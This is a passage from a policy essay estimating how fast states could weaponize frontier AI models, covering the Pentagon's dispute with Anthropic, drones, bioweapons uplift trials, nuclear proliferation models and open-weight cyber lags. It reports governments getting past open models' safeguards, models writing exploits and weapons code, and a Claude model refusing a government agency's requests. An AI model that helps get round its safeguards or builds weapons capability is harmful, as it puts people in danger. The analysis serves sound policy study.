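| Gemini on GenAI.mil, December 2025 | 2 years after the first public Gemini | Host network, security approval |
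| Mythos at the NSA, April 2026 | None: about 2 months before general sale | Who had access |
| ChatBIT, June 2024 (research paper) | 11 to 16 months | The model, by fine-tuning |
| DeepSeek in Norinco's P60, February 2025 (maker's claim) | Weeks | Connection to a vehicle |

The two-year figures overstate how long the integration work took. They run from the first version of each product, and much of that time passed before the Pentagon wanted the models or the models were good enough to be useful. The table also doesn't show how long it took before officers could depend on the result.

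### A limit that existed only in the contract

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that Claude could go on GenAI.mil only if the company dropped every usage restriction and accepted a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a person making the decision.

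On 24 February 2026, after months of emails and draft clauses, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label usually given to companies from hostile countries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to serve national security needs, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the designation. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

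Lin found that the two restrictions were purely contractual, and that Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. A commander who decided to ignore the contract could therefore have put a civilian model to a forbidden military use, unless the model itself refused.

The case is less clear for autonomous killing than for surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough to fight without human control. If he was right, the contract forbade something the model couldn't yet do well, and substantial engineering would have remained even after the Pentagon got the clause it wanted. His main worry about surveillance was that the model would be too useful, in ways that existing law did not anticipate.

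A contract also restrains a customer only if it has no other supplier. At the February meeting Hegseth said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Yet Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, told Fortune that the department's leaders had been alarmed by how dependent they were on one supplier. The two statements are compatible because other companies had suitable models but lacked approval for classified networks. The Pentagon took about two months to sign the seven agreements that reduced this dependence. A smaller country with fewer suppliers might have had to accept the restrictions or go without the technology.

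The courts have divided. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, though she noted that the Pentagon could buy its AI from whomever it liked. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld a second designation under a different law. By two votes to one, the judges held that this law can apply to a supplier without hostile intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). They accepted the government's fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Staff there had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic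 later resolved the problem.

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court distinguished Lin's reasoning without rejecting it, so both rulings stand. The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own contracts, while Lin's injunction still blocks the broader measures. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Relations have meanwhile improved somewhat, and Trump met Amodei twice at the White House in one week that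 autumn.

The quarrel did give rivals information. Newspapers reported in January 2026 that the Pentagon wanted AI without a supplier's restrictions, and by August a court order showed which uses the existing terms allowed. But this became public only because a company was willing to refuse and a court published its findings. A government without such a company or court could make the same change in private.

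### How long it took to replace Claude

The ban also provided a rough test of how hard it is to remove a model from a military system, though forecasts differed widely. A source close to Palantir said swapping models was simple, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* But Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reported that Maven contained many prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude. Instructions that work well with one model can work badly with another, so engineers would have to test and perhaps rewrite them. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, gave the longest estimate. He told Reuters, in a story carried by WDEZ, that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

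The Pentagon took a little over seven months to stop using Anthropic's products. It missed its deadline at the end of August and announced in October that it had stopped. Its staff were still using Claude the week before for intelligence work and operations against Iran, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, a Spanish version of the BBC's report. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed these systems were not "plug and play".

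She may be right, but seven months isn't a reliable measurement. The Pentagon was fighting a war with the tool it was trying to remove, and nobody has explained why it missed the deadline. Officers who liked Claude had little reason to hurry while the courts might still overturn the ban. The replacements also inherited data connections, secure computers and trained analysts, which an army starting from nothing would have to create. On the other hand, removing a model from every system in a huge department is a bigger job than installing it in one system. The episode does show that changing the model alone can take months in an organisation that already has everything else.

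### Electricity rather than a bomb

This would not surprise political scientists who study how armies adopt new technology. Their work is the best reason to think that AI still has a weaponization step, which is to change the organisation that uses it.

Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), holds that an armed force's ability to adopt an innovation depends on how much it costs and how much the force has to reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and reorganisation, which helps explain why so few navies have mastered them. Nuclear weapons are extremely expensive, but in Horowitz's account they require comparatively little reorganisation, since a government can give a few bombs to a small, separate unit and leave the rest of the army as it was. Commercial AI looks like the reverse, because a subscription is cheap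 but an intelligence staff that wants to benefit has to change who reads what, who checks it and who answers for mistakes.

Horowitz has also compared AI to electricity. Lonergan (2025) takes up the comparison in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, writing that AI is something armies build into other capabilities rather than a military capability in itself. She points out that plans to deter a rival from developing very powerful AI often assume that effective military adoption will follow automatically. The claim that holding a model is close to holding a weapon rests on the same assumption.

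Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe developed the comparison in *Engines of Power* (2023), which uses electricity as its main case. They call electricity, steam and computing general-purpose technologies because many industries use them and each needs many further inventions to be very useful. Ding and Dafoe argue that such technologies affect military power broadly but late, and partly by making the whole economy more productive. Armies that can draw on a strong civilian industry benefit most. Factories show why the delay can be long. Power companies opened their first central stations in the early 1880s, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. The large productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors instead of one big engine.

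The comparison with electricity may exaggerate the delay for AI. Factory owners had to buy motors and put up new buildings, while a language model runs on computers and networks that armies already own and takes instructions in ordinary language. Some military uses of electricity also came quickly. Guglielmo Marconi founded his wireless company in 1897, and the Royal Navy was using his sets in its manoeuvres two years later, though radio took far longer to change how fleets and armies fought. The history of electricity is therefore a much better guide to the full effect of AI on military power than to when the first useful application will arrive.

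In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay (who also studied Stuxnet) give a more specific reason for delay. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. AI makes prediction easier, but a prediction is useful only if the data are good and somebody has decided what the organisation wants. Supply and maintenance often meet both conditions. A spare-parts office, for example, has years of records and a fairly clear goal. A commander in a new war has neither, because the enemy is hiding, the past is a poor guide, and people disagree about how many casualties an objective is worth. In Lonergan's summary, they conclude that AI will streamline planning and logistics but won't replace human judgment in the fog of war. She also cites Edward Geist's argument that AI may thicken that fog by making military deception more effective.

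Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before language models could draft a plan, criticise it and propose alternatives, and some of what they called judgment now looks more like a task for a machine. But better models don't remove the need for data about a particular enemy, and a model can't settle what a government is willing to risk. Their theory could still fail in practice if commanders got good results from models using sparse and misleading wartime data, but nobody has published a test of this.

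Organisational change takes time and is hard to avoid, so it meets two of the conditions for a weaponization step. It fits the condition on civilian purpose less well, because companies that adopt a model do much of the same work. Some military work, such as connecting a model to target lists or teaching staff to check proposed strikes, has little civilian purpose, but it happens inside headquarters, where outsiders are unlikely to see it. Unlike building a bomb, which is finished on a particular day, organisational change also has no obvious end, because an army can always get better at using a model.

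### Testing for uses that can kill

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, give a different reason to think a step remains. They argue that a commercial model used in weapons or targeting decisions should have to meet the same standards as other systems whose failure can kill people. In engineering, assurance means producing evidence that a system meets such a standard.

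It starts with a threshold, a level of risk above which somebody has to act. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped invent modern risk analysis, proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year for every million people. People may dispute that figure, but a reactor's designers can calculate whether they meet it. Governments have not agreed on such a figure for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies have filled the gap with a looser idea of "safety", which often means that a model follows human intentions. Engineers use the word to mean that a system won't harm people or its surroundings. A model can be safe in the companies' sense and still be unfit to help choose targets.

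Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as the standard for AI systems, because these fail in unexpected ways that differ from human mistakes. The Pentagon's evaluations of Claude compare the model's answers with those of earlier models and of people. That seems a sensible way to judge a tool for summarising reports, but by their argument it would be a poor basis for trusting the same tool with targeting, since a model could match analysts on average and still make a rare, disastrous mistake that no analyst would make. In their view, established engineering principles would rule many current AI systems out of military use altogether.

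A general model that sometimes identifies a missile launcher correctly is more like a nuclear device than a nuclear weapon. Before an officer could rely on it, it would need trials with damaged sensors, false data and an enemy trying to fool it, and these trials have little use outside the armed forces. How long they would take depends on the reliability threshold, so nobody can quantify this part of the weaponization gap without one.

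### What a state in a hurry could skip

A government can decide not to wait. Harney's estimate of the time needed to build a uranium bomb was long partly because his team assumed American standards of reliability, and a desperate state might accept a model that fails more often than a peacetime inspector would allow. Courts may not slow it down either. In March, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the Pentagon's designation, and in April the judges declined, citing their reluctance to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The case was about a supplier rather than a safety test, but it suggests how much freedom a government may have in wartime. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that lower standards could weaken the army that adopts them, because adversaries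 can exploit a model's flaws. That is a good argument against skipping assurance, but a frightened government might skip it anyway.

Capable agents could also do some of the integration themselves, because much of it is programming, such as converting old databases, writing the software that connects them to the model and checking that nothing has broken. The Maven workflows that Reuters described suggest that people were already using Anthropic's tools for some of this work, and Lin's order mentions defence contractors that had built products partly with Anthropic's technology. But the slowest steps on record are ones that governments can shorten and a model can't, such as granting the model a security clearance or getting an intelligence agency to share a database with an army it doesn't trust.

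The most damaging reply is that an army can finish the work in peacetime. Claude had been on classified networks for more than a year when the war with Iran began, and American forces used it in that war although the president had banned it the day before. Its existing uses needed no further conversion. In March, Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) reported that Maven would become a "program of record", a status that makes it easier for the whole military to adopt. Each office that uses such a system for routine work has less integration left to do in a crisis. A state that finished a bomb in peacetime would cross a line that other governments care about, but no one has defined such a line for giving supply clerks a language model.

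Peacetime preparation has limits. Staff practise on peacetime data, against opponents who aren't yet trying to deceive them, so they may learn habits that fail in war. Horowitz's point about organisations also applies before a crisis, because if adoption takes years, only a state that started years earlier will have finished when the crisis begins.

### First use and dependable use

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different endpoints. A state with a suitable contract and an approved network can give some analysts a new model within weeks, as the NSA apparently did with Mythos. A state could start running an open-weight model on unclassified documents in an afternoon. For first use in planning and intelligence, the weaponization gap is short where the approvals and data connections exist, and probably months where they don't.

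Effective use at scale means that many units depend on the model, know its weaknesses and fight better because of it. Maven is the nearest to a measured case. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that about 20 people in an American army corps using Maven had matched the work of a targeting staff of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By then the project was seven years old, and the corps had spent several of those years practising with the software and asking its makers for changes. Most of that work came before frontier models were added to the system, so the result is stronger evidence for patient integration than for language models.

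Evidence that frontier models have helped anyone win a battle is much thinner. People who had worked with the Pentagon told the BBC that Claude was fundamental for processing large amounts of information. Hegseth praised its "exquisite capabilities" three days before he banned it, and an expert told Reuters that its continued use after the ban was the clearest sign of how much the Pentagon valued it. These statements suggest that officers found Claude useful, but they don't show whether it found targets that analysts would have missed, how many of its suggestions were wrong, or whether American forces hit more of their intended targets. Answering those questions would take a comparison of similar units with and without the model, or at least a count of its errors, and neither is public. Some of the witnesses also have an interest in the answer. Anthropic told the court that its government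 customers had only ever praised Claude's performance, but a supplier has reason to say this in a lawsuit about whether its product is dangerous.

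## Drones, pathogens and bombs: uses that still need a physical step

Armed drones, biological weapons and nuclear bombs still require a weaponization step, because someone has to make or buy a physical object however good the model's advice is. AI may shorten parts of that step. An intelligence staff, by contrast, can run a new model on computers it already has.

### What a drone needs besides a model

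An autonomous drone finds its target, or at least completes its attack, without a person steering it. Software makes this possible, but a drone programme has several other parts.

| Part | What a frontier model can contribute | What the state still has to do | Little civilian purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airframe and engine | Help with design | Buy or build them | Not for small drones; mostly for combat jets |
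| Sensors | Software that interprets the images | Buy cameras that work at night and in bad weather | No |
| On-board chips | Help in writing programs small enough to fit | Obtain light chips that use little power | No, since cars and robots use them |
| Munition | Very little | Make or buy it, and fit it safely | Yes |
| Field testing | Simulations and analysis of the results | Fly against jamming and decoys | Mostly |
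| Production at scale | Help with planning | Find factories, workers and a steady supply of parts | Not for small drones |

Only the munition and the field tests clearly meet the civilian-purpose criterion. A farmer's drone and a soldier's can share a frame, camera and chip, so arming a hobby drone is quick, though larger aircraft take much longer to arm.

The X-62A, an American test aircraft, shows how long the software can take when the hardware already exists. The aircraft, a modified F-16, first flew in 1992. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme to develop AI pilots for close-range air combat. By August 2020 one had beaten an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. AI pilots first flew the X-62A in December 2022, and in September 2023 one fought a mock dogfight against an F-16 with a human pilot. Over 21 test flights, engineers changed more than 100,000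 lines of flight software. It took about a year to succeed in the simulator and three more to reach a mock dogfight in the air. Even then, the X-62A carried safety pilots, and nobody fired a weapon.

New airframes have taken over a year just to reach a first flight, which comes long before an armed squadron is ready. In April 2024 the US Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to build uncrewed fighters that would accompany crewed ones. The General Atomics aircraft first flew in August 2025, 16 months after the decision, and Anduril's first flew in October, after 18 months.

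Production can be slow even for cheaper systems. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous systems within two years, but according to press reports at the deadline, it had fielded only hundreds. The reports also described trouble finding software that could coordinate drones from different makers, so hardware wasn't the only cause of the delay. Ukraine expanded production much faster under the pressure of war. It had only a handful of drone makers when Russia invaded in 2022, and its government says it made well over a million drones in 2024.

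A state with thousands of drones in storage has already done the slow work of building them. It could add autonomy through a software update, then test the drones as much as its commanders require. But the software doesn't have to come from a frontier model. The programs that flew the X-62A, for example, were specialised ones trained in simulated battles.

People use general models to write weapons software. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists conventional weapons among seven kinds of misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, the cases involved code linked to firearms, missiles, armed drones and bombs, and six were tied to users in China, Russia and Yemen. Details of the Yemeni activity point to the Houthi movement, which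 has fired missiles and drones at ships since 2023. A group like that already has the hardware, so it could quickly use better code.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Biological weapons also need materials and equipment, but much of the concern about AI is that it could replace expertise. Part of that expertise is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't easily write down, such as how to recognise by eye that cells are unhealthy.

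*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether models help beginners in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

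Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent). This result gives no sign that AI helped, but too few people succeeded to rule out a benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

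Other measures were more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. It also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling. An increase much larger than that looks unlikely for these models and users.

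Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements. The models gave good step-by-step instructions but were often wrong when they had to analyse genetic sequences or choose specific materials. A beginner may not notice such mistakes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A state would employ people at least that well trained, so the trial probably understates how much a model could help one.

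The trial also left out much of the physical work. Its organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project. A real programme would have to obtain its own laboratory and materials, and then produce and deliver a weapon, steps the trial didn't attempt to model.

Its models date from mid-2025, and most of the newer evidence comes from tests on computers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes one such study, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, with help from either Reflection's model or a competitor's. The company concluded that neither model gave them material help. That is a strong conclusion from a small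 sample with a significant outlier, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials with more capable models.

Machines could also take over some of the handwork. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tests for AI agents, reports that an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which then joined pieces of DNA. This replaces a skill people would otherwise have to practise, but someone still has to own the robot and supply it with the right materials. Participants in the laboratory trial had no such tools, so a similar trial with automated equipment might turn out quite differently.

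### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds for the help a model could give with chemical and biological weapons. The first, CB-1, concerns known weapons. According to the summary in *CB Threat Models*, a model meets it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it to cause catastrophic damage. The second, CB-2, concerns new weapons, and a model meets it if it could do the job of the experts whose scarcity now limits work on them.

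On 1 September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 met CB-1 but not CB-2. Three weeks later it reached the same finding for Claude Opus 5.5, which still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

The CB-1 finding does not necessarily contradict the laboratory trial, because it concerns models about a year newer and measures something different. The trial counted how many novices finished the work. CB-1 is a developer's judgement about what a model could help someone do, and a cautious developer will apply it before anyone has proved in a laboratory that the model can help.

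CB-2 matters more for states, because a state with a weapons laboratory already employs people who know more than a science graduate. In June, Anthropic called its CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models, according to a copy of its system card titled *Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups.

The wording of the threshold had also changed by then. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the earlier version focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new one requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it could affect the result. A model that greatly speeds up a competent state laboratory without replacing its best scientists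 might have met the old threshold but would not meet the new one. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that Anthropic's judgement depends heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human work and would be expensive for outsiders to repeat.

A model that met CB-2 would still remove only the shortage of experts. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which killed more than a dozen people with nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained chemists, plenty of money and a purpose-built chemical plant, but the plant never worked as planned. Better advice might have solved some of these problems, but the sect would still have needed the plant, the chemicals and people to run it.

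States may have done much of this already. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably have active chemical or biological weapons programmes, and argues that frontier models could accelerate them. Outsiders would have trouble detecting this because much of the early research looks like medicine. The Indian Express reports that in May 2026 a scientist used Claude to prepare a grant application for work on a mosquito-borne virus. Such work can help with vaccines, but Anthropic found signs that this project was meant for a military research body. The company blocked activity of this kind without being sure of its purpose.

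### Could AI shorten the work on a nuclear weapon?

AI may also change the nuclear case. If a model could supply some of the practical know-how that weaponization requires, a programme that lost experienced scientists, as Iran's did, would be delayed less.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, think that models may guide less experienced staff through weaponization. No one has to build a model for this purpose, since companies already compete to make their models good at mathematics, programming and science. They attribute to Montgomery the opposing view that states may struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programmes. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is so common that most states will already have people who can use it well. They compare this to Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the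 military's drone operations. The laboratory trial gives some reason for caution, because written advice did little for novices' practical skills. Nuclear engineers aren't novices, though, and nobody has published an equivalent trial with them.

Allison and Herzog don't estimate how many months AI would save. Their model is about whether a state could hide a weapons programme. They give one score, *P*, to technologies that help a state build and conceal a bomb, including AI, 3D printing and computer simulation. Another score, *D*, covers technologies that help outsiders detect the programme. The difference between them is the Relative Advantage Index:

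RAI(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*)

Here *t* is the number of years after 2025. *P* starts at 20 and *D* at 50, so detection begins 30 points ahead. These scores have no units and were chosen to reflect a general view that detection currently has the advantage.

*P* rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, because even perfect design advice can't overcome limits on material and production. *D* rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve detection after a crisis. When *P* and *D* are equal, outsiders have roughly an even chance of finding a covert programme, and they never have less than a 10 percent chance. Together, states begin an average of one such programme every 20 years (0.05 a year). One justification for this rate is that about ten states have the technical knowledge and each might have a 0.5 percent chance of trying in any year.

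The simulations combine three speeds of AI progress with two detection policies. Ordinary policy brings two modest upgrades in ten years, while a crash programme, or "moonshot", brings three large ones in the first six years. Some versions add opportunism, in which up to four times as many states try once *P* is far ahead. The last four columns give the expected number of undetected programmes in ten years.

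| AI progress | Doubling time of *P* at first | Ordinary upgrades | Crash programme | Ordinary upgrades, with opportunism | Crash programme, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 36 months | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive | 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative | 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

An expected 1.44 undetected programmes corresponds to a 76 percent chance of at least one. The paper concludes that better detection works well against slow or moderate AI progress but not against the fastest progress. In that case it favours controlling the technology itself and reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

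These are simulations, and Allison and Herzog call the index a heuristic rather than a prediction. The results depend mostly on when *P* overtakes *D*. In the fastest scenario with ordinary upgrades, this happens after about 1.1 years, leaving 8.9 years. Multiplying 8.9 years by 0.05 attempts a year and a 90 percent chance of escaping detection gives 0.40, the same result as the simulation.

The results therefore depend heavily on the starting scores and ceilings. The crash programme raises *D* to 82, while the fastest AI raises *P* to almost 120, so the assumptions ensure that detection falls behind. With limited AI, the crash programme nearly eliminates the risk for ten years, but on the same curves *P* would overtake *D* about four months later unless governments upgraded again. One of the paper's sensitivity results also looks wrong. The paper reports that raising the minimum chance of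 detection from 10 to 15 percent halves the risk in the fastest scenarios, but its formula gives a fall of only about 6 percent.

The model's assumption about pace is more persuasive than its numbers. Companies improve AI continuously for commercial reasons, while inspectors may wait years for money and permission to use a new tool. If AI helps weapons programmes, detection could fall behind for a while, even if it eventually helps inspectors just as much.

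The value of a shortcut in knowledge depends on what a state already has. In 2022 Iran needed about a year to build a weapon, nearly all of it for weaponization, so a model that halved this work would have brought a weapon about six months closer. A country that had not mastered enrichment would first need many years to do so, and the same saving would hardly change its timetable. Allison and Herzog suggest that AI and 3D printing might also help make enrichment equipment, but the state would still have to build and run the plant. Likewise, better software may be enough for a drone force with full warehouses, but it would fall far short of what a force without factories needs.

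## Breakout time when the last step is short

How much a short last step matters depends on how long the other stages take. A state that could convert a model in a day would still have to wait if it lacked a suitable model or the computers to run it.

### Adding up the stages

For a nuclear programme, the time from the decision to a deliverable weapon is:

*time to a weapon = material + weaponization + delivery*

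Breakout time in the standard nuclear sense is only the first term. AI has no accepted equivalent of that term, so AI breakout time here means the whole time from the decision to a stated military use:

*AI breakout time = model + safeguards + integration + inference compute*

The model term is the time a state needs to get a model good enough for the purpose. The safeguards term is the time it needs to get a version that doesn't refuse. The integration term covers connecting data, getting security approval and training staff or, for a cyber operation, preparing the tools and studying the target. The last term is the time it needs to get enough inference compute to run the model at the scale the purpose requires.

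Adding the times for each stage assumes that the state finishes one stage before it starts the next. A state in a hurry won't do that, as American analysts recognised in their 2015 estimate for Iran. When stages overlap completely, the total time is that of the longest stage. For example, an army can order servers and organise its databases long before it has the model it wants.

Warning time is a subtraction:

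*warning time = date the capability is usable − date of detection*

Breakout time is the most warning a rival could get, because nobody can detect a move before a state makes it. A rival that notices only when the first attack succeeds gets no warning.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A state without a frontier developer can download open-weight models, and several groups have measured how far these lag behind the best closed models. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

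The lag in cyber skills seems somewhat longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gives a lag of 4 to 7 months for two Chinese models. On short tasks that test single skills, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's model did worse than a model seven months older that hadn't been at the frontier even when it was new. Seven months therefore probably understates DeepSeek's lag on long operations, although AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

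In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. On one test of exploit writing, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). This suggests a lag of about four months. But *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch's cyber index. Anthropic, which published the first comparison, competes with Z.ai and has cited the danger of such models to defend restricting its own releases. Even so, the two estimates are only a few months apart.

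Military users also care about reliability, and open models take longer to catch up on that. Moonshot's Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in July, a little over three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But it succeeded in only 1 of 10 attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

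These lags measure the wait for an open model as good as today's best closed one. A state that can make do with an older model doesn't have to wait. Whether an older model is good enough depends partly on what defenders have done in the meantime. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. By the time a state gets the same capability months later, the software's owners may have already fixed the easiest flaws.

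Fixing a flaw can also help an attacker by revealing where the flaw is. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users to build working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### Three states and two uses

We can use these lags to roughly estimate breakout time for three kinds of state. The first has a frontier developer on its soil. The second has large data centres but only open-weight models. The third also has only open-weight models, and it lacks large data centres.

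Each state wants a model as good as today's best closed one. In the cyber use, the state disrupts lightly defended company networks in a rival's economy, with no particular target. In the planning use, a first group of its intelligence analysts works with the model on classified documents. All figures are in months, and an asterisk marks an illustrative assumption rather than a measurement.

| State and use | Model | Safeguards | Integration | Inference compute | Total, one stage at a time | Total, with overlap |
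|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer: cyber | 0–1* | 0–3* | 0–2* | 0–1* | 0–7* | 0–4* |
| Frontier developer: planning | 0–1* | 0–3* | 1–6* | 0–1* | 1–11* | 1–6* |
| Data centres, open models: cyber | 4–7, from AISI | 0–1* | 0–2* | 0–1* | 4–11* | 4–8* |
| Data centres, open models: planning | About 4, from Epoch AI | 0–1* | 1–6* | 0–1* | 5–12* | 4–6* |
| Neither: cyber | 4–7, from AISI | 0–1* | 0–2* | 0–2* | 4–12* | 4–8* |
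| Neither: planning | About 4, from Epoch AI | 0–1* | 1–6* | 1–6* | 6–17* | 4–6* |

In the last column, the state obtains the model and then removes its safeguards. Meanwhile, it works on integration and looks for computing power.

The assumptions about safeguards depend on who has to cooperate. A willing developer can supply a less restricted version almost at once, but one that refuses could take the government to court, and the dispute could last longer than the three months in the table. A government doesn't need the developer's cooperation to get past a published model's safeguards. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's with simple techniques in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop the government testers from using it to attack their networks.

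Integration times are the same for all three states, so the differences come from the other terms. The range for planning follows the American experience, which was weeks on an approved network and months without one. The low end for cyber reflects how little human work some attacks now need. Kumari describes a test in which a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit. The test took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and it cost $20.40.

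Even the third state can afford to rent inference compute on a small scale. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But a government would be foolish to put its intelligence files on rented foreign machines, so it has to buy and secure its own for planning. A state willing to wait might need less equipment. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year or less.

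Once the stages overlap, the states without a frontier developer have the same total breakout times, because the state without data centres can buy computers while it waits for the model. That state would be at a greater disadvantage if it wanted to run thousands of cyber operations at once or equip a whole army.

Having a frontier developer may help a state very little with planning. Integrating a model can take as long as open models take to catch up, so a state that starts early with a mediocre open model could be ready before one that has the best model but an unprepared staff. The early starter would have to redo some of the work when it changed models, as the Pentagon found when it replaced Claude.

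If today's open models are good enough, the model term drops to zero for everyone. On these assumptions, and if the steps overlap, cyber breakout takes at most about two months and may take only days. Many criminals and spies already seem to be in this position, since most ARTEX users choose cheap Chinese models.

The totals would be very different for an attack that must disable a particular air-defence network on a particular night. Integration could then take months or years longer, in which case a few months' lag in the model would hardly matter.

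### Detection at the end of the first stage

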